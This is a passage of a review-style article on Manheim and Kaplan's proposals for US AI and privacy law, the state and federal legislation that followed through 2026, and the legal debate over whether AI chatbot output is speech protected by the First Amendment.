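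Self-regulation adds little. Trade associations such as the Digital Advertising Alliance publish codes of conduct, but their harshest penalty for a company that ignores the code is to refuse it membership.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, covers every industry. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. In January 2019, France fined Google about $57 million. The GDPR also applies to foreign companies that sell to people in the EU or monitor them, so Manheim and Kaplan credit it with "filling the void in U.S. privacy law".

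Manheim and Kaplan overstate how strict European law is. They write that companies can't share personal data across borders without the person's express consent, and cite a 2006 news story, published ten years before the EU adopted the GDPR. The GDPR lets data move freely within the EU. Companies can also send data elsewhere without consent if the European Commission has approved the destination's privacy protections, or if they use safeguards such as standard contract terms.

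Congress was still legislating one industry at a time in 2026. PYMNTS's *Congress Considers Overhaul of Federal Financial Privacy Law, But There's a Catch* (2026) describes a proposed rewrite of the rules for financial data. In June the House passed a separate bill on children's online privacy and safety, but key senators opposed it, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*.

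### The "law of the horse"

A general privacy law need not mention AI, so Manheim and Kaplan also have to explain why AI needs its own laws. They draw on a 1990s dispute about internet law. Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, argued in 1996 that law schools didn't need a course on internet law, just as they didn't need one on the "law of the horse", because general rules about sales and injuries already covered horses. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, answered in 1999 that the internet deserved separate attention because software, like law, controls behavior. He called statutes and agency rules "East Coast Code" and software "West Coast Code". For example, a programmer who makes a website record every visit in effect sets a privacy rule that no legislature voted on.

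Manheim and Kaplan think Lessig won that argument, and they want a "law of the AI horse". Until legislators act, they say, developers will govern AI through the software they design.

Manheim and Kaplan give the opposing view only a sentence, but it deserves more. Laws on discrimination, fraud and product safety already apply whatever tool a company uses. A landlord who rejects tenants because of their race breaks the law whether or not they use software to do it. General laws also don't need a definition of AI. Manheim and Kaplan's definition ranges from hand-written expert systems to deep learning, so a statute that used it would regulate a lot of ordinary software.

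The case for AI-specific laws is strongest where existing rules depend on something an AI system lacks, such as intent, or on evidence that a company does not disclose. It is weaker for privacy, as Manheim and Kaplan partly concede when they say Congress could achieve many of their aims by copying the GDPR or the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), neither of which is an AI law.

Manheim and Kaplan drew on two main models for regulating AI itself. The first was the European Parliament's 2017 request that the European Commission propose laws on robotics. By their account, the Parliament wanted a register of AI systems, liability for harm, a code of ethics for engineers, records of the steps behind each AI decision, and a European agency for robotics and AI. It also wanted to codify the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories. The second model was the Asilomar principles,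 which came out of a conference on beneficial AI in January 2017. Under one principle, the power of advanced AI should improve, not subvert, the civic processes a healthy society depends on. California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. The EU adopted an AI Act in 2024, the kind of dedicated statute that Manheim and Kaplan wanted from Congress.

### The nineteen recommendations

They offer six proposals on privacy in general, four on the data that AI uses, and nine on AI itself.

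| Area | What Congress should do |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Treat informational privacy as a fundamental human right |
| Privacy | Require companies to build privacy into their products, and give them incentives to do so |
| Privacy | Make companies ask for consent in advance (opt-in) |
| Privacy | Require full openness about later uses of data |
| Privacy | Impose liability for collecting, using or trafficking in data without consent |
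| Privacy | Recognize people's ownership and control of their data |
| Data used by AI | Set specific privacy, security and anonymity standards, with penalties and a right to sue |
| Data used by AI | Put connected devices and data fusion under regulators and outside auditors |
| Data used by AI | Promote blockchain or similar records so that people can own and sell their data |
| Data used by AI | Require human supervision of algorithms that use personal data, and reasons for automated decisions |
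| AI | Require transparency and accountability in design, and access to training and operating data |
| AI | Require results that disinterested outsiders can reproduce |
| AI | Override the third-party doctrine, the state action doctrine and the intent requirement in cases about AI |
| AI | Enforce ethical principles for people who build and use AI |
| AI | Require openness in AI development, systems and databases |
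| AI | Keep autonomous systems from deciding matters of fundamental rights |
| AI | Narrow the legal immunity of large platforms that do too little about disinformation |
| AI | Limit the market power of AI companies, breaking them up where appropriate |
| AI | Add two laws to Asimov's: human well-being comes first, and autonomous systems must disclose what they are |

In a footnote, Manheim and Kaplan call their privacy proposals a "wish list". They were "not optimistic" that Congress would adopt their recommendations soon, and thought it might take "a major event or systemic reconfiguration". Some later laws resemble items on the list, but that doesn't show that the article influenced them. California passed the CCPA before the article appeared, and legislators could have borrowed from the GDPR instead.

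### Consent, liability and ownership

Opt-in consent would probably change the most. It requires a company to ask before using someone's data, whereas an opt-out rule lets the company use the data until the person objects. Many people never change a default, so the choice of rule strongly affects how much data companies get.

American lawmakers have mostly favored letting people opt out of uses of their data. The CCPA lets Californians opt out of the sale and sharing of their data. Congress has passed no general privacy law. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, describes unsuccessful bills from 2022 and 2024 and one that House Republicans introduced in April 2026, the *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act*, or SECURE Data Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). That bill would let people opt out of targeted advertising,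 data sales and profiling that leads to significant decisions about them. Companies would need advance consent to process sensitive data. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of Congress passing a general privacy law by the end of the year was "vanishingly small".

California has made opting out easier. Websites could ignore the old "Do Not Track" setting, but Californians can now turn on a signal such as Global Privacy Control, which any business that sells or shares personal data must treat as a valid request to stop. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), which would amend the details of this rule, the request also covers pseudonymous profiles linked to the browser. The SECURE Data Act provides only for a study of such signals.

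Manheim and Kaplan rely heavily on consent, which is a little odd because they also think online consent is mostly meaningless. Their answer is the GDPR's higher standard, under which silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count and a company can't make its service conditional on agreement. But people can still click "yes" without thinking. At a House hearing on the SECURE Data Act in June 2026, the Oregon Republican Cliff Bentz said he often does, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Consent is also only one of several legal grounds for using data under the GDPR, so European companies can often use data without asking.

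Data minimization, a limit on what data companies may collect, would protect people who don't read the terms. The SECURE Data Act includes such a limit, but bases it on whatever purposes the company discloses. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told the hearing that businesses could therefore keep collecting data "however they please" if they disclosed this in a privacy policy.

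Manheim and Kaplan want both individuals and regulators to be able to sue. Lawmakers have mostly preferred enforcement by regulators. The CCPA gives individuals a limited right to sue, and the SECURE Data Act would give them none. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the CCPA, does impose penalties. In November 2026 it announced a fine for the car rental company Hertz in *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Regulators can pursue cases in which each person has lost too little to hire a lawyer, but they have limited staff and must leave many violations alone, which is the usual argument for letting people sue.

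Data ownership conflicts with the first item on the list, a fundamental right to privacy. Such a right is a good reason to stop people from signing their privacy away, and the SECURE Data Act would void any contract that waived the rights it grants. But people could sell their data if it were their property, and those who need money would have the most reason to. They would probably get little, since Facebook earned about $54 a year from each North American user and couldn't pay them more than that for long. Manheim and Kaplan explain in a footnote that by "ownership" they mean the control over data that the GDPR already gives Europeans. That definition removes most of the conflict, but it leaves unclear why they also want people to "monetize" their data.

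Blockchain, the tool Manheim and Kaplan proposed for this, is a shared record that many computers copy. Each entry is mathematically tied to the one before, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. This creates another difficulty, because the GDPR and the CCPA give people a right to have data deleted. A designer can resolve the conflict by storing the data elsewhere and putting only a record of permissions on the chain, but that record can't stop a company from using data it has already copied.

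Getting data deleted is hard even when it isn't stored on a blockchain. Under the SECURE Data Act, a company that got someone's data from a third party could respond to a deletion request by keeping the data and opting the person out of most uses. Many of the profiles that worry Manheim and Kaplan would remain, because data fusion depends on data from third parties.

### Audits and automated decisions

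California has adopted part of what Manheim and Kaplan wanted on outside audits. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, Kaplan's employer in 2019, reports that new rules under the CCPA require annual, independent cybersecurity audits. Businesses that make over $100 million must certify their audits by April 1, 2028, and the smallest have until 2030, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). A cybersecurity audit tests how well a company keeps intruders out, so a company could pass one and still build profiles that would alarm its customers. Some businesses must also assess the risks of their data processing, but they need only send the agency a summary and a statement that they did the assessment.

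Reproducible results would give outsiders a stronger check. If a bank used an AI system to screen loan applications, an independent tester could submit thousands of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's neighborhood and count how often the decision changes. The tester wouldn't need to understand the model's reasoning, which is why Manheim and Kaplan recommend this especially for deep learning. For the test to work, the bank would have to keep a copy of the system as it was when it made the disputed decisions.

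Colorado has moved away from mandatory testing. It passed an AI-specific law in 2024, delayed it, and replaced it in May 2026 while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were challenging it in court. The new law relies mainly on notice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

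Both states' rules on automated decisions start on January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). California's apply when a business uses automated decision-making technology for major decisions about financial services, housing, school admissions, employment or healthcare, according to Mondaq. People get notice, access to information about the technology's use, and a right to opt out. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025) reports that California's privacy regulator had already "significantly narrowed" the rules in May 2025.

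California's rules are much weaker than what Manheim and Kaplan proposed. Manheim and Kaplan would forbid autonomous systems from deciding matters of fundamental rights, whether or not anyone objects, while California requires each person to notice and opt out. California's rules also cover only businesses, so they wouldn't help a defendant like Eric Loomis, whose risk score went to a judge.

Manheim and Kaplan overstate the GDPR's reach when they suggest that it may already keep AI out of sentencing, bail and parole entirely. A separate EU directive, not the GDPR, governs criminal prosecution and punishment. The relevant GDPR right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing, as they note, so it doesn't apply when a judge weighs a score with other evidence. They also list exceptions in a footnote, including one for decisions that the law authorizes.

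The list doesn't resolve the problems that openness would create. Manheim and Kaplan admit in their footnotes that publishing source code and training data would undermine trade secrets. They suggest stronger patents for AI inventions and "property-like rights" in data for the companies that hold it. But their privacy proposals would also make people owners of their own data, so a person and a company would own the same record. Publishing the data could also allow those people to be re-identified, and open systems would help the propagandists Manheim and Kaplan fear. Giving regulators and auditors confidential access would avoid most of these problems, though the public would have to trust the auditors. The SECURE Data Act resolves one such conflict in the companies' favor by denying people access to their own data where it would reveal a trade secret.

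### Private power and platform immunity

Manheim and Kaplan's proposal to "override" constitutional doctrines is more modest than the word suggests. In a footnote, they accept that Congress would struggle to extend the Constitution to private companies, and they suggest creating parallel rights by statute, as in the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by private employers and businesses. Congress could write such a law to prohibit unjustifiably unequal results from an AI system, without requiring proof of intent. The civil rights clause of the SECURE Data Act adds no such protection, because it only forbids companies to process data in ways that federal discrimination law already prohibits. The third-party doctrine has changed more, but the Supreme Court made those changes, in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

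Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Manheim and Kaplan would narrow that protection for large platforms that fail to take "technologically feasible steps" against disinformation. They would do the same to the protection in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, although it covers copyright and has little to do with false news.

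Narrowing Section 230 would do less about disinformation than Manheim and Kaplan imply, because removing a platform's immunity doesn't give anyone new grounds to sue. Someone defamed by a post could sue the platform, but a false story about immigration or vaccines often defames nobody. Courts would also have to decide what is technologically feasible while tools for detecting fakes remain unreliable. A platform afraid of lawsuits might delete accurate posts, and the First Amendment limits how far Congress could go in requiring platforms to delete posts.

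Manheim and Kaplan want to break up dominant firms because they think control over so much data gives a company political power. They report that Facebook had acquired 67 competitors, Amazon 91 and Google 214, and that American antitrust enforcement had been in a "deep freeze" since the early 2000s. Federal enforcers have since sued Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company.

But a breakup might do little for privacy, because two smaller companies competing for advertisers could each collect as much data as they can. Germany's competition authority addressed data fusion more directly in February 2019, when it prohibited Facebook from combining users' data from different services without their voluntary consent. Manheim and Kaplan mention the German order, but their list includes nothing like it.

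### Washington and the states

Most of the new American law has come from the states. By June 2026, 22 of them had general privacy laws, and Quinlan reports that Oklahoma, Louisiana, Alabama and Vermont have passed laws that take effect in 2027 or 2028. Manheim and Kaplan noticed in 2018 that technology companies were starting to lobby for a federal law that would displace state ones, as the SECURE Data Act would. At the June hearing, the Florida Republican Gus Bilirakis called the state laws a "confusing" patchwork, which is close to Manheim and Kaplan's complaint. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, replied that the bill would take away Californians' ability to delete their data from all data brokers in one step. A single national law would end the patchwork but could leave many people with less protection. Manheim and Kaplan don't say in their list whether states should be free to go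 further.

The Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this. As of November 29, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast, none of the main attempts to override state AI laws was a statute.

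The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, from the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. A draft they released in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, incident reporting and third-party auditing, which Manheim and Kaplan wanted more of. It would not affect state rules for companies that use AI, general state laws or state protections for minors. On November 19 Trahan called for a version that would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and they will have to decide who judges whether a state law is more protective.

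## The 2024 argument about AI and free speech, and the reception of Manheim's work

Several of the laws that Manheim and Kaplan proposed would control what AI systems produce or require companies to disclose information. Such laws must satisfy the First Amendment, which forbids the government from abridging "the freedom of speech". Manheim addressed this problem with Jeffery Atik, a Loyola colleague who also teaches AI law, in "AI Outputs and the Limited Reach of the First Amendment", published in the Washburn Law Journal in 2024. Manheim and Atik contend that generative AI cannot be a speaker because it does not participate in communication, according to the summary in *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025). If they are right, legislatures have far more freedom to regulate a chatbot than a newspaper.

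### What depends on calling it speech

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy. The law must be substantially related to an important interest, though the government must also show that the harm is real. Atkinson and colleagues illustrate the difference with *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court agreed that source code is speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny to export limits on encryption software, because the limits concerned what the code did. A law that doesn't restrict speech at all normally needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim.

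Whether AI output counts as speech would not affect many of the 2019 proposals. A bank that uses a model to reject a loan applicant has made a credit decision, and its duties are the same in either case. The classification matters more for rules on disinformation and openness. If the First Amendment protects AI output, requiring a license before a model is released could be a prior restraint, a ban imposed before anyone has spoken, which courts almost never allow. Mandatory reports on harmful output could count as compelled speech, though Atkinson and colleagues note that courts are less strict about purely factual disclosures in commerce.

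In a passage that Atkinson and colleagues quote, Manheim and Atik warn that protecting AI output would probably prevent courts from treating AI as a product or attaching liability to harmful output. It could also give companies "free rein to collect and use personal information as data inputs". They had given a similar warning in an opinion piece on social media, quoted in Loyola Marymount University's *U.S. Supreme Court Case Helps California Regulate Social Media*. If platforms enjoy absolute protection, they wrote, "the next step is for AI to have such rights as well".

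The warning about liability is too strong. Newspapers have First Amendment rights and still pay damages for defamation. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, points out that a law may punish chatbot output whose content the First Amendment does not protect.

Manheim and Atik's argument about products is stronger. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became severely ill after using an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product, so the readers could not use the strict rules that apply to a defective appliance. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* relies on *Winter* to argue that chatbot answers aren't products either.

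A 2023 ruling gives some support to the warning about privacy. A federal judge blocked California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act partly because its limits on collecting and using children's data infringed online companies' speech rights. An appeals court upheld only part of that order in 2024. But the problem predates chatbots. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of pharmacy records for drug marketing, which it treated as a restriction on speech. Even if Manheim and Atik won the argument about AI output, this obstacle to privacy law could remain.

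### No speaker, and a limited right to listen

In the 2023 working paper that preceded their article, Manheim and Atik argued that the First Amendment does not protect AI output unless it merely adapts or reports what a person has said, according to Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. On that view, the First Amendment would protect a candidate's speech read out by a chatbot, but not a new argument the chatbot composed for the candidate.

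American courts recognize a right to hear as well as a right to speak. Manheim and Atik argued that the right to hear covers only "human generated communications". Without that limit, a chatbot's users might have a free speech claim even if nobody is speaking.

In 2019, Manheim and Kaplan complained that an algorithm can escape constitutional limits because courts look for human intent and don't find it. The 2024 argument also starts from the absence of a human, but concludes that the output therefore lacks constitutional protection. The two positions are consistent, and together they would shift power over AI from companies to legislatures.

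The boundary around human words is hard to apply, however. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so almost any answer adapts human words in some sense. A translation seems to be protected, but a summary of ten newspaper articles is harder to classify, especially if the model chooses which articles to trust. Authorship is also hard to prove. According to an article in Lawfare, people can rarely tell from ordinary text whether a person or a model wrote it, and no existing tool can reliably sort the two at scale. A court would need a rule for when authorship is unclear, and presuming machine authorship would strip protection from human writers.

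Other scholars reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Atkinson and colleagues rely on intention, comparing models to "stochastic parrots", systems that produce likely sequences of words without meaning anything by them. They accept that some output may be protected when a developer has directed the model to produce it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* describes a test of "speech certainty", under which output is speech only if the speaker knew what he said when he said it.

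Salib (2024) bases his argument on what developers are trying to do. A video game conveys something its makers designed, but a system like ChatGPT can produce innumerable opinions that neither its makers nor its users have conceived or endorsed. Salib compares the developer to a parent, whose child's speech isn't the parent's own expression. Unlike Manheim and Atik's 2023 argument, his doesn't need to limit the right to listen so that it covers only human communications. He accepts that the First Amendment still applies, though less strictly, when the government regulates listening or the tools people use to speak, so a law on chatbots would face some review but usually not strict scrutiny.

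### Creators, users and listeners

Volokh and colleagues agree that AI programs have no rights and "no self to express", but they identify three groups of people who do have rights.

The first is the people who create the models. Companies choose the training data and use human feedback to change the answers, which Volokh and colleagues compare to a publisher setting up a newspaper to report reliably. They make this argument cautiously, because companies do many things that influence what they publish, including hiring and firing, and the First Amendment can't protect all of them. The model also produces text that no employee wrote, saw or could have predicted.

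Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, is more confident. He says that selecting data, setting a model's objectives and shaping its guardrails are editorial choices, like those of a newspaper editor or the organizer of a parade. As an example, EFF, a digital rights group, says in a court brief that a company might tell human raters during training to reward answers that match the scientific consensus on climate change and penalize answers that deny it. The model's answers on climate would then reflect a human choice, but it is much less clear that the company is expressing anything when the model recommends a recipe or encourages a delusion.

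Users also have rights as speakers. Someone who asks a model for a draft, edits it and publishes it has used a tool, and courts already protect the use of tools for making speech. Several appeals courts have held that people may film police officers in public. Volokh and colleagues use this to answer Manheim and Atik, arguing that a camera isn't human either, but its owner can show the recording to others. They anticipate the objection that a person decides what to film, and reply that a person also decides what to ask a chatbot. The comparison works well for the published draft but is weaker for a private conversation in which the user has no plan to say anything to others.

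Volokh and his colleagues, like Barthold, think the people who read the output have the strongest claim. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office withheld foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court relied on the rights of the American addressee. Readers also have a protected interest in reading Aristotle and Machiavelli, even though dead people generally have no constitutional rights. A person deciding how to vote can learn as much from a chatbot's argument as from a foreign government's magazine.

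But the magazine and Aristotle's works had human authors. The precedents establish that a reader's right doesn't depend on the author having constitutional rights, but not that the right can exist without a human author, which Manheim and Atik dispute. The better argument for readers is that the First Amendment protects listening because citizens need information and arguments to govern themselves, and the usefulness of these doesn't depend on who or what composed them.

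Barthold also gives a reason not to let the government regulate the company instead of the reader. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court refused to let a city hold a bookseller responsible for an obscene book regardless of what he knew about it. A bookseller facing that liability would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books too. An AI company facing heavy liability for any bad answer would have a similar reason to make its model refuse to discuss whole subjects.

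The greatest weakness of the no-speech position is that it could let a hostile government control what AI says. Volokh and colleagues imagine a state that restricts AI output criticizing the government, or discussing abortion or climate change. If such output isn't speech and its readers have no right to it, free speech law gives courts no obvious reason to strike down the restriction. Manheim and Kaplan wanted to protect democracy from manipulation, and a legislature that could dictate chatbots' political answers would have a powerful means of manipulating voters.

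Defenders of the position could adopt a limit from *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992). In that case, the Supreme Court held that even where a government may ban a whole category of unprotected speech, such as fighting words, it generally may not ban only the examples that express views it dislikes. Under the same rule, a state could regulate chatbots but could not single out those that criticize the governor. But a court applying the rule would have to admit that chatbot output expresses views, which is a problem for the theory.

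### A law on chatbot messages to voters

Suppose a state bans using AI to write and send voters messages for or against a candidate in the 60 days before an election. If a campaign worker writes a message and software only inserts each voter's name, both sides would protect the message, because the words are the worker's.

A campaign might instead give a model its platform and let it hold thousands of separate conversations with voters. In Manheim and Atik's 2023 view, the model's replies are mostly unprotected because they go beyond reporting what the candidate has said, so the state would need only a rational justification for the law. Under Volokh and colleagues' approach, the campaign is speaking through a tool and voters are entitled to listen. A court would then probably apply strict scrutiny, because the law singles out messages about candidates.

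The state would then struggle to justify the ban. Its best evidence would be experiments showing that chatbots can change political opinions, but campaign speech is meant to persuade voters, so the state can't treat persuasion itself as the harm. Preventing deception is a better justification, but a ban that also covers accurate messages is much too broad for that purpose. The state could instead require a label or prohibit false statements about when and where to vote. The Supreme Court suggested in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit such statements when the speaker intends to mislead. Under Salib's approach, courts would apply an intermediate kind of review to the ban, and the result would depend more on the state's evidence.

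The hardest version of the case has almost no human involvement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* describes a hypothetical in which the inventor Stephen Thaler tells an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI" and lets it choose the targets, the words and the places to publish. The system then acts more like an independent campaigner than a campaign's tool. Thaler's own claim is weak here, and Manheim and Atik's view is most attractive. But voters who read the posts would have the same claim as before, so Volokh and colleagues' argument would still protect the messages.

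A disclosure law is easier to defend under every theory. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot to influence a vote while deliberately misleading voters about whether it is a bot. Volokh and colleagues think some disclosure rules for AI may be constitutional, because more information serves listeners. Such rules resemble one of the 2019 proposals, which would require autonomous systems to disclose what they are.

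### What the courts have decided

The first American court to address the question directly left it open. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot platform Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had become attached to a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Barthold calls that conclusion contrary to law and logic.

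The ruling was narrower than that sentence suggests. According to Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, the court said it was "not prepared" to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. Conway also let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, which is hard to reconcile with Manheim and Atik's limit on listeners. She allowed product liability claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. A family could therefore challenge missing age checks, for example, without asking a court to judge the content of a conversation. The parties settled before any court could rule further, and a trial court's ruling does not bind other judges.

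Conway drew on a doubt Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The Supreme Court's majority treated a platform's decisions about which posts to display under its own content rules as protected editorial choices. Barrett joined the majority but asked whether that protection would still apply if the platform's owners let an AI tool determine what was hateful and decide which posts to display. A human might then have made no expressive choice about any particular post.

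Lower courts have begun to rule on questions that *Moody* left open. California restricts feeds that platforms personalize for minors based on their past behavior. Daily Journal's *Is an algorithmic feed speech?* reports that Judge Edward Davila refused to block those provisions, holding that the platforms were unlikely to show a First Amendment violation. A critic at AEI, a conservative think tank, objects that this reading of *Moody* is too narrow and exploits questions the Supreme Court had set aside. According to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit has largely upheld a refusal to block the law, though it sided with the industry on a rule about hiding "like" counts. These cases concern the ranking of human posts, so they bear only indirectly on text that a model writes.

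California's laws on election deepfakes have fared worse in court. In 2024 Christopher Kohls made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video with an AI-generated imitation of her voice. Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and that September he signed AB 2839, a law against distributing materially deceptive election content. A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label such content. Kohls sued. Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled in August 2025 that it violated the First Amendment. He also rejected AB 2655, ruling that Section 230 overrode it.

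Manheim and Atik's theory would not have saved AB 2839. Kohls chose the subject, wrote the joke and published the video under his own account, so the video had a human speaker, whatever software he used to imitate Harris. Most political deepfakes, including the campaign advertisements of 2026, also have human speakers. The theory matters for systems that compose and send messages with little supervision, which were not at issue in Kohls's case.

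### How later writers have used the two articles

Volokh and colleagues engage with Manheim and Atik only in footnotes, two of which contain real criticism. One disputes the limit on listeners, and the other uses the example of the camera to dispute the requirement of a human creator. A third just cites the working paper for its claim about human words. Their objections respond to the 2023 version and came before the published article.

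Atkinson and colleagues quote the published article's warning about liability and privacy to show why the question matters, and cite it again for the idea that AI doesn't take part in communication. They say they are building on such work, but their argument depends more on the model's lack of intention. They are also more open to listeners' rights than the article is, writing that users generally have "either weak or no" right to receive model output.

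The 2019 article reached a general audience through an adaptation that Kaplan published under her own name in the January/February 2025 issue of Deseret Magazine. Kaplan keeps the article's main argument, which runs from data collection through behavioral advertising to elections. She adds a prediction that generative models will create a new advertisement for each person, based on "values, goals, fears, hopes and dreams", instead of choosing from a fixed stock as earlier systems did. That would make a person's profile more useful to a manipulator than it was in 2019, if tailoring works as well as she assumes. The experiments on political chatbots found that tailoring added little.

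Some older claims needed more revision. Kaplan still presents Cambridge Analytica as proof that profiling can significantly affect elections, despite the British regulator's findings, and describes the third-party doctrine without mentioning *Carpenter*.

Her proposals are milder than the 2019 ones. She asks for audits of high-risk systems, explanations of important automated decisions, a national privacy law, international agreements and public education. She doesn't repeat the calls to break up dominant companies, narrow Section 230 or override constitutional doctrines.

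The magazine's introduction is more alarming than the essay. An editor's note describes Kaplan as arguing that unregulated AI presents "an existential risk that could result in a totalitarian cyberdystopia". Kaplan does not use the phrase "existential risk" in the essay. She warns of a threat to "the foundations of democracy itself" and ends with a hope that AI will serve humanity "rather than subjugate it". Even in the editor's version, the danger is lasting oppression rather than extinction. She and Manheim had set aside the risk of extinction in 2019. Manheim did not sign the essay, so neither the editor's phrase nor Kaplan's later views can be attributed to him.
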